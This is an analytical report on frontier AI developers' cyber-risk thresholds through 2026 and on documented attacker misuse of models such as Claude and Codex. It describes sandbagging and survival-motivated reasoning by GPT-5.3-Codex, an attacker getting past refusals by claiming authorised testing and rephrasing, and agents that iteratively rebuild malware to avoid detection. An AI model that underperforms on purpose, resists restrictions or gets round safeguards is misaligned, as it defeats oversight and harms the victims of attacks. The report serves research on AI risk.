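Later results make the precaution look more justified. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, and GPT-5.5, released eleven weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 7. If OpenAI had waited until a model could carry out long attacks, it would have had very little time to prepare.

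Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found another reason to distrust low scores. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI did not report this behavior in the hacking tests. Apollo also found that the model was much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, and said this may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on models being unable to cause harm.

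### High becomes ordinary

OpenAI then treated GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High. On 5 May, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) extended the rating to the Instant line, OpenAI's models for everyday chat. In July OpenAI applied it to all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. A month later OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of two of these models, both also rated High. Within six months, OpenAI had gone from applying the rating to a coding tool as a special precaution to applying it routinely to its chatbot's models.

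The evidence had also become stronger. In the GPT-5.5 card of 23 April, OpenAI cited the model's work on real software as "important evidence that GPT-5.5 has High cybersecurity capability", which goes further than saying that tests had failed to rule that capability out. Irregular thought that GPT-5.5 might remove some bottlenecks to scaling attacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which is almost word for word one of the two conditions for High.

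The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-5.5 attempt its 32-step attack on a company network before release. According to OpenAI's card, the model finished one run in ten, and the best result for any model was three in ten. The institute judged that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once it had access. Such a network is less well defended than a "reasonably hardened" target. Experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.

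By July, OpenAI no longer hedged, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that even the two smaller models "do reach our High threshold". OpenAI had replaced its old CTF puzzles with 63 harder ones, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, scored 96.7% on the new set.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI still made claims of inability, but about a higher level of capability. It argued that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were not Critical, and its main evidence was a test called VulnLMP.

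VulnLMP is much closer to real research than a CTF puzzle is. The model gets the source code of widely used, hardened software and a framework that lets it pursue many lines of investigation for days. A crash counts only as a lead, and for more credit the model has to produce evidence of real impact that a separate checking system can confirm.

GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws in hardened software and in some cases gained partial control, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought its main weakness was judgment. It searched widely enough but was poor at choosing which leads to pursue further and at turning a crash into control. Sol wasted less effort on dead ends and made more progress on one flaw that GPT-5.5 had failed to exploit, but it also produced no complete attack, including in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds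 could not cover every way of combining the model with other tools.

OpenAI inferred from Sol's failure that the smaller models Terra and Luna were not Critical either, since they had done worse on simpler tests. This inference is reasonable but may not always hold, because in August 2025 the small version of GPT-5 had beaten the large one on the cyber ranges.

Sol's card came out on 9 July. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. The claim about Sol may well have been correct, but it did not cover Astra, which was already running inside the company. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, so OpenAI could not leave the question until release, as it had with High. It paused internal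 work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, because it had seen the model complete the kind of browser attack that Sol had not managed. In February, by contrast, the company had applied safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because its tests could no longer rule out that the model met the threshold. By September OpenAI had retired two of the three tests behind the February decision, its CTF set and CVE-Bench, because they were too easy to be informative. It had also replaced VulnLMP with newer benchmarks and expert-led tests.

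On a strict reading, Astra may still not meet the first condition for Critical, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. The expert-led results that OpenAI published concern one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's tests on 22 pieces of software like those in its own systems, nearly all with previously unknown flaws, provide some further support: Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke 1. Irregular's zero-day results also count, though none involved a fully hardened target. Whether all these results amount to "many" is a matter of judgment. OpenAI may have called Astra Critical slightly early by the letter of its own definition, but calling it late would have been a much worse mistake.

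In December 2025 Axios described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release to the public. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached that level, arguing that its safeguards were strong enough.

### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the same month it reported the espionage campaign. It used ASL-3 safeguards, as it had for Opus 4. In the conclusions of the system card, Anthropic considered two thresholds, neither related to hacking: the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the ability to raise a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of the best.

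So a high score on a cyber test could not by itself trigger stricter safeguards under Anthropic's policy, although it could under OpenAI's. Anthropic had instead promised "ongoing assessment", which committed it to keep assessing its models but not to take any particular action based on the results.

Where Anthropic did have thresholds, it was running into the same trouble as OpenAI, and wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It had set scores below which it could easily conclude that a model could not replace a researcher, and Opus 4.5 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore also asked 18 of its staff, all heavy users of the model, whether it could replace a researcher. None believed that it could, and Anthropic concluded that the model fell short. Three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's preset scores in cyber, and OpenAI,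 unlike Anthropic, stopped claiming that its model fell short.

Employees who use a model all day may know things about it that a benchmark misses. But a survey of them is hard for an outsider to check, and they have a stake in the answer.

In March 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was the closest it came to a claim of inability about cyber in early 2026. It could no longer say this of Mythos Preview in April, and it gave the new model only to selected partners.

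That month, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and released it with safeguards, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated company attack, and that it did slightly better on isolated expert-level tasks. But Mythos Preview had written a complete remote exploit for FreeBSD on its own, while GPT-5.5 had produced no complete attack in OpenAI's tests on hardened software. By OpenAI's definitions, Mythos Preview might have been a borderline case for Critical.

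Anthropic's caution over Mythos Preview shows that a company can restrict a model without first arguing about whether a target was "hardened". But when a company decides case by case, outsiders cannot predict the decision or say afterwards that the company broke its own rule.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind reached a borderline result before OpenAI did. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, the company wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyber capabilities, but judged that the model still fell short of the dangerous level. These findings are consistent because the early-warning threshold is meant to be reached first.

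OpenAI's canary thresholds are also a kind of early warning, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded differently when a model passed. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as though it had reached the dangerous level, which it calls High. Google DeepMind did not treat passing the warning as enough to conclude that a model had reached the dangerous level. The two companies' models could still be similar in ability. Because the companies used different tests, we can't tell from the labels which model was more dangerous.

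### The conclusions in order of date

| Date | Developer and model | Conclusion or decision on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | No catastrophically risky capabilities; no formal threshold |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early-warning threshold passed; still short of the dangerous level |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Below High |
| 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High; later models expected to cross soon |
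| November 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 safeguards; no cyber threshold in the release conclusions |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI, future models | Plans to prepare as though each could reach High |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High for lack of consistency |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High not ruled out; treated as High |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Access limited to selected partners |
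| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High, below Critical |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical |

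## How have attackers used frontier models since the 2025 campaign?

While developers were revising their conclusions, attackers were using some of the same models against companies and governments. Investigators have since described attacks by Russian spies, criminals who blackmail companies, a political activist, and an amateur.

The evidence varies a lot between cases. An AI company can read what an attacker typed into its model, but it often can't see what happened to the victim. A security firm that investigates a break-in can see the commands, but it usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them. The best evidence comes from chat logs that attackers carelessly leave where others can find them.

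Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable ones, so they do not show what misuse usually looks like.

### Russian espionage

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukrainian and other European governments and on companies that make military drones or their parts. At least one member spoke Russian. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group.

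The group used Claude at every stage. Claude researched targets, set up the websites and emails that tricked people into giving access to their accounts, ran commands on some victims' systems, and helped extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

The group also automated the work of rebuilding malware once security products can detect and block it, which used to slow spies down. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if any did, change the program and retest it until none did. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past defences faster than defenders can build them. The qualification is fair, because Anthropic gave no figures for how long a rebuild took or how long the new version went unnoticed.

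Anthropic says that people stepped in mostly to refine the instructions behind these workflows. In the same report, it says that a person chose each target. Both may be true, since choosing a target takes much less time than attacking it. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access to accounts, ran on a schedule with nobody involved.

The spies took emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

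CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. But Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, and Anthropic did not say how many the group broke into.

### Criminals who reached their victims' customers

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several groups it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. The groups had their own tools but similar methods and aims.

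One affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", which could mean the whole breach or only the theft of the tokens.

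The figure of 200 mostly reflects how many customers kept their data with the same supplier. Someone who broke into that supplier without a model could have reached the same records, but would have had to do more of the work themselves. According to Anthropic, these criminals often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data from a long list of targets, and left it to examine each system, write the necessary scripts and keep trying until it finished.

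In a different breach of a software supplier, the attackers took data from thousands of customer organisations. By Anthropic's account, Claude played a smaller role in this breach, helping the attackers understand how the supplier's systems worked and build tools for copying data in bulk. This breach affected more organisations than the other one but was apparently less automated.

Another victim, a technology provider, lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, the criminals got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

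People still handled the extortion and sometimes profited in other ways. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was robbing.

The criminals also stole their victims' API keys, which let software use an AI model and bill the key's owner. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the activity initially looked like the owner's. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems in every instance, not its own.

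### A lone activist

In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The campaign lasted a month, and the activist used only stolen API keys throughout.

Claude helped the activist write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns. Other stolen files included party donors' details and school or university applications from minors.

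The activist then built a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks. Anyone who visited it on the dark web could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. Building such a service takes a lot of ordinary programming, which is what these models do best.

The case is better evidence that one person can now do a team's work than that AI can turn low-level activists into serious threats, which is how Anthropic presents it. Anthropic does not establish how skilled this person was beforehand, and someone who thinks to hide their traffic among that of the stolen keys' owners is probably not a complete beginner.

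### The amateur who breached 14 companies

A case from June 2026 provides much better evidence of low skill. An attacker had broken into a server and was using it as a base for more attacks. When the owner found out, he copied the attacker's entire working folder and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the folder contained logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including the attacker's instructions, the tools the models used and the models' reasoning.

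The copy of Claude Code was also stolen, from a software developer whose machine had been compromised on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later, somebody copied the developer's entire server to a machine the attacker controlled.

The attacker's instructions were often as vague as "recon this". According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they had worked and collected the data. The attacker made little use of Codex. The logs show that the attacker broke into at least 14 companies.

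Claude also estimated what the stolen data was worth and ranked the victims by value in a report titled "Goldmine". But the logs contain no sign that the attacker made any money. Like the espionage group of 2025, he told the models that the work was an authorised security test. In the 1,000-odd sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, mostly when he asked how to profit from the data. He could usually get around these flags by rephrasing the request.

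He was inexperienced and careless. He asked Claude to help with a CV that contained his full name and education history, and later confirmed his home internet address to it.

The case closely resembles the novice example in the standard inability argument, except that OALABS describes breaches of companies, not of critical national infrastructure. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation behind the frontier by the time OALABS published its findings. He relied mainly on Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had set no cyber threshold, and used GPT-5.2-Codex too little for the case to provide much evidence about OpenAI's decision to rate that model below High.

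OALABS was reluctant to recommend more refusals because professional testers make the same requests as criminals, and its own researchers had run into Claude's restrictions while building a tool to analyse the logs.

### Attackers looking for unknown flaws

In May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and that Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

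A group of Chinese-speaking hackers set up a standing research programme. Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-10007, identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One of them had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another.

The students' group had Claude take apart the software in security products and network equipment, guess where the flaws were, write exploits and test them on the group's own copies of the products. Claude kept working while the group's members were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed in its own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and produced working exploits for several families of network equipment.

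This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement in March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic based that statement largely on Firefox, a difficult target, and a model that usually fails to exploit a browser may still help people attack other targets. The students could choose easier ones and give Claude their own tools, notes from earlier attempts and as many tries as they liked.

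The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also gained the ability to change a retailer's live systems. Anthropic does not connect any of these thefts to the new flaws. People mainly built the workflows and read the results, but they also took part once the group had a way into a network.

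### Attacks with nobody at the keyboard

In September 2026, Google described criminals whose AI agents had collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that Google had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end.

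On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main example was a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system monitored widely used software for new fixes and compared the code before and after each one. It identified the flaw from the difference, then wrote an exploit and launched it, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. It used both frontier models and models running on the attackers' own machines.

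Google found the system's code and a server containing data from victims. The data suggested the attackers were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites. Google called the hackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or a country. The comments are fairly weak evidence, since anyone can write one in Russian. The victims' data is better evidence that some attacks succeeded, although it doesn't establish how much harm they did.

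Computer worms have spread by themselves since the 1980s, but a person had to write each worm's exploits before releasing it. Exploit_agent could write an exploit for a flaw its owners didn't know about when they started it. This changes the risk for anyone who installs updates late, like the hospital with the neglected server, because attackers no longer need a person to study the fix first.

People still had to build exploit_agent and supply it with API keys. Google's claim to have found the first such attack also depends on a fine distinction between minimal human involvement and none, which probably doesn't matter to victims. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described operations that attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days "with minimal human input or supervision".

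### An autonomous attack that failed

Autonomous attacks do not always succeed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who had connected a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to an open-source agent framework and sent the agent instructions through Telegram. In a session from May 2026, the agent chose a publicly known flaw, downloaded an exploit and searched for vulnerable machines. When this failed, it compared ten kinds of product, picked a more promising flaw and started again.

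The second attempt failed too. The agent found three machines running vulnerable versions, but the exploit needed a form that could be used without logging in, and the agent found none. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker after the initial task, so the agent seems to have made these decisions by itself. None of its autonomous attacks fully compromised a target.

The hacker's manual attacks were much more successful. He stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. AI may still have helped him with these attacks. Unit 42 found signs that he had used Codex, configured to use GPT-5.4, in the folders where he developed exploits, and it found a correlation between those folders and the successful attacks. It could not confirm what Codex had done, because he had turned off storage of Codex's responses.

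Unit 42 wrote that the agent had done "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". This seems exaggerated. In the part of the session Unit 42 describes in most detail, the agent checked about forty addresses and found three candidates, which a competent person with a script could do quickly. The agent's ability to change plans without being told was more impressive.

Unit 42 also suggested that the hacker chose DeepSeek because the safeguards on Western models got in his way. OpenAI provided some evidence for this when it confirmed that its systems had refused prohibited requests and disabled an account it believed was his. There is much less evidence about Claude. The recovered Claude Code history had only ten entries, which were connection tests, checks of the model and a request to install software. None of them shows the hacker asking Claude to attack anything, or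 Claude refusing.

The investigators learned all this because the agent made a mistake. When the hacker asked it to start a file server, it exposed his entire home folder to the internet, including his keys, target lists and session logs.

### The internet provider

Microsoft's account of a break-in at an internet provider has strong evidence of the intruders' speed but much weaker evidence of what the AI did. Maniath and Jasmin (2026) published the findings on 1 December in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the intruders were searching subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered. They placed remote-control programs on three other servers within 13 minutes.

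The compromised machines were communicating with a server that hosted the control page for CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform made for authorised security testing. This links the attackers to the platform but, as Microsoft acknowledged, does not show which actions the AI took and which a person took.

The intruders' behaviour also suggests that they used AI. After each failure they quickly changed an account, a tool or a route and tried again, and they ran several parts of the attack at the same time. A good hacker with prepared scripts might do much the same, though probably not as fast. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) adds that Microsoft saw the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body and a national rail operator. Similar habits alone are weaker evidence of AI than the control page.

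The owner of CyberStrikeAI discontinued it in late November because attackers were misusing it. Around the same time, the intruders replaced it on their server with a modified version of ARTEX, another AI attack framework. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) had already linked ARTEX to a state-backed group in October. Withdrawing a framework therefore does little to stop attackers who can download a different one.

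### No cyber misuse found on Anthropic's strongest models

In its September report, Anthropic says that all the cyber misuse it found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Mythos or Fable, its most capable models. This is the most important finding for the inability argument.

The attackers therefore did all the damage in Anthropic's cases without Mythos Preview, which was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. Anthropic names the model lines but not the versions, so some attackers may have had an Opus model later than 4.6. The spies, the activist and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates could all do serious harm with models Anthropic was selling to the public.

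Limited access is one plausible reason why attackers don't seem to have used Mythos. Only selected partners had Mythos Preview, and it came out more than four months into the report's nine-month period. An attacker with a stolen key would presumably get only the models that the key's owner could use, and few owners had access to Mythos.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously robbed hotel booking and financial technology platforms, stole API keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed. This is good evidence that access controls stopped one determined group, though Anthropic did not identify the model it was after. Limited access is a less complete explanation for Fable, which Anthropic has released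 to the public.

Anthropic says its safeguards "greatly reduce" Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks, and they may well have helped. But if attackers had tried to use the model and failed, Anthropic should have records of the blocked attempts, and the report gives no count of them. The amateur got past Opus 4.5's refusals with a simple cover story, so Mythos's safeguards would have to be much better to explain the result.

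Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of these models. The activist operated for a month on stolen keys, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one for three weeks, so attackers can hide among legitimate customers for some time. But Anthropic did eventually catch those people. Missed detections could explain the whole pattern only if misuse of the strongest models were rarer or better hidden than misuse of the others. It could be better hidden if only the most careful attackers got access.

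Anthropic reports one exception, a non-cyber case in which someone used a Fable or Mythos-class model for illicit distillation (training another model on its answers without permission). Access limits and safeguards therefore did not prevent every kind of misuse, but Anthropic detected at least some of it.

Finally, the attackers may not have needed anything stronger, since a criminal who already has an employee's password has little use for a model that can break into a fully patched browser. Anthropic says the attackers relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, and that no operation depended on an entirely new technique.

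The published evidence is not enough to determine how much each of these explanations contributed. If limited access was the main reason, attackers will probably start using models as capable as Mythos once they can get them easily. If weaker models were already good enough, wider access would make less difference to these attackers, and restricting only the strongest models would not have stopped them.

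## How much do the models add to what attackers could already do?

Criminals were breaking into companies and blackmailing them long before they had language models, so an attacker who used a model might have done just as much harm without it. To measure uplift, investigators have to compare what the attacker did with what the same attacker would have done without the model. They can observe only the first, so they have to estimate the second from earlier years, other attackers or experiments.

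Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't is becoming less useful because so few work without it. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says it is safe to assume that every threat actor uses AI in some capacity and has benefited. If almost everyone uses AI, a particular attacker's use of it is hardly evidence that it helped.

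### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It does not define these measures, but depth seems to mean how far an attacker gets into a victim's systems.

Speed is the easiest effect to check from outside, because a victim's logs usually record when each command ran. In one of the suspected ShinyHunters cases, the intruder went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The company could confirm that time, but not how long the intruder would have needed without Claude.

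Outsiders can also partly check the scale of an attack by counting the victims who come forward, but ordinary software can make large attacks possible too. One of these criminals downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. He used a standard scanning tool that doesn't need a language model, so Claude's contribution was probably to save him some of the work of building a system around it.

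The hardest effect to check is whether a model helped an intruder get further into a network. Victims rarely publish how far an intruder got, and investigators can't tell whether he would have got stuck without the model unless they know how skilled he already was.

### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated detection and its own investigations. The study excludes banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques.

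Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Most of these attackers wanted help preparing an attack more than help inside a victim's network.

The percentages describe people Anthropic caught and could write about in detail. People who used other models or escaped notice may behave differently. Everyone in the study used Claude, so there is no unaided group to compare them with, and the 67.3% measures use rather than uplift.

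Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three ratings: how threatening the attacker was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could have done. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

Guru and colleagues added the ratings instead of multiplying them so that an attacker with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it means the share can rise without any rise in damage. They say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

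The study also acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the increase in scores. If Anthropic got better at spotting people in the middle of a break-in, it would ban more of them, and the scores would rise even if attackers had not changed. The study argues that attackers' requests changed too. Searches for user accounts on victims' systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. These shifts are fairly small, and better detection could also produce them. The study also concludes that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a selected set of accounts cannot establish this.

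### A ledger of reported attacks

Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced a public ledger of attacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have. By 17 November 2026 the ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 of them and graded the evidence for each:

- **Confirmed (146):** the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, and has evidence such as recovered prompts.
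- **Strong (110):** a credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that looks machine-written.
- **Suspected (33):** the evidence is thin or second-hand, or is only the attacker's own claim.

The ledger separately records how much of each attack the AI carried out. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 cases and semi-autonomously in 67. In the other 197, it only assisted a person.

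| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The grades measure confidence that an attacker used AI, so AI may have made no difference even in a confirmed case. The ledger also covers more than hacking, and many of its early entries are frauds that used cloned voices or faked video calls.

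Some of the growth surely comes from reporting, because AI companies and security firms now look for AI in attacks and publicise it when they find it. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. Miessler says he has definitely missed some attacks and got others wrong.

Increased reporting is a weaker explanation for the rise in the share of attacks in which AI did the work, because a general increase would also add attacks in which it didn't. Publishers may find autonomous attacks more newsworthy, which would inflate the share somewhat. But the rise from none of 27 attacks to 79 of 177 in two years probably reflects a real change in how attackers work, though not necessarily in how much they steal. A real change is especially plausible because attackers had few good coding agents in 2024.

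Incident databases can also omit the details that matter most for measuring uplift. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written entry in another tracker, attributes the hacker's successful manual attacks to conventional methods. But Unit 42 found signs of Codex in his manual work too, so the case is not a clean comparison of the same attacker with and without AI.

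### Zero-days that attackers exploited

Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as an exploited zero-day when attackers use it before a fix is public. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The 2025 total of 90 was below an earlier record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). So there was no sign of a surge before 2026.

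The August figure is unlikely to be due to chance. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. But they aren't fully independent, because attackers often combine several flaws in one attack, and an investigation of one group can expose many at once. A single month is also weak evidence of a trend.

Defenders may also be searching harder. Google's count includes a flaw that Claude finds for Mozilla only if somebody had already exploited it. But defenders who monitor their systems more closely will discover attacks they used to miss. Google warns that its numbers cover only what it tracks and can change as it learns of past incidents.

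The count also does not separate flaws that attackers found with AI from those they found without it or bought. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) nevertheless concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. That is plausible given what the models can do in laboratory tests, but the monthly totals do not show how many of August's 22 zero-days attackers would have found without AI.

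### Breaches and losses

The US telecoms company Verizon found in its annual study of data breaches that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Software flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon partly blames AI, because attackers now exploit known flaws within hours instead of months.

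But owners also took longer to patch their systems. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time grew by 11 days in a year, which would leave more machines exposed even if attackers were no faster. The 31% is also a share of breaches, so it can rise just because fewer of them start with a stolen password.

Verizon's study uses data from 2025, before Mythos Preview and most of the cases in which AI did attack work itself. Its section on AI is also not independent evidence. The blogger jcmunera explains that it analyses 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught using Claude. The sample comes from the first eleven months of the period that Guru and colleagues studied.

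TeckNexus' *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* reports that ransomware was still pervasive but that ransom payments were declining. The decline is weak evidence that AI had not made extortion much more profitable by 2025, since payments also fall when victims have better backups or refuse to pay.

Nobody can total the losses for 2026 until the year is over, and even then the total may not show how much AI added. Anthropic's high estimate of the yearly cost of cyberattacks is ten times its low estimate, so AI could add tens of billions of dollars in damage without anyone detecting it in the figures.

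### Experiments with people

An experiment can supply the missing comparison by randomly choosing who gets to use a model and who works without one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, which the research institute RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that made up a complete attack. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

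The gains in completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

With 157 people, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If half were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups could be as wide as 22 points. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if real.

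AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work on every task. Refusals also hindered people who had AI. The model refused a request from half of them, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups.

This trial is the best independent support for what OpenAI and Anthropic concluded in mid-2025, since it gave people some of the same models and found little uplift. But the participants used the models as chatbots, not inside an agent framework like the one the espionage group had built.

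RAND soon gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each one in under an hour, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

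The retest had no novices and no control group, so it was not a trial. One model also saved time by building on a break-in left by another model. But the first study gives a rough baseline. If almost no novices can finish the harder chains by themselves, and Claude Code can finish them for anyone able to install it, the uplift on those tasks is close to the maximum possible. Sperisen and colleagues did not run the 2025 models in Claude Code, so it is unclear how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting a model act on its own. The targets also had no active defenders.

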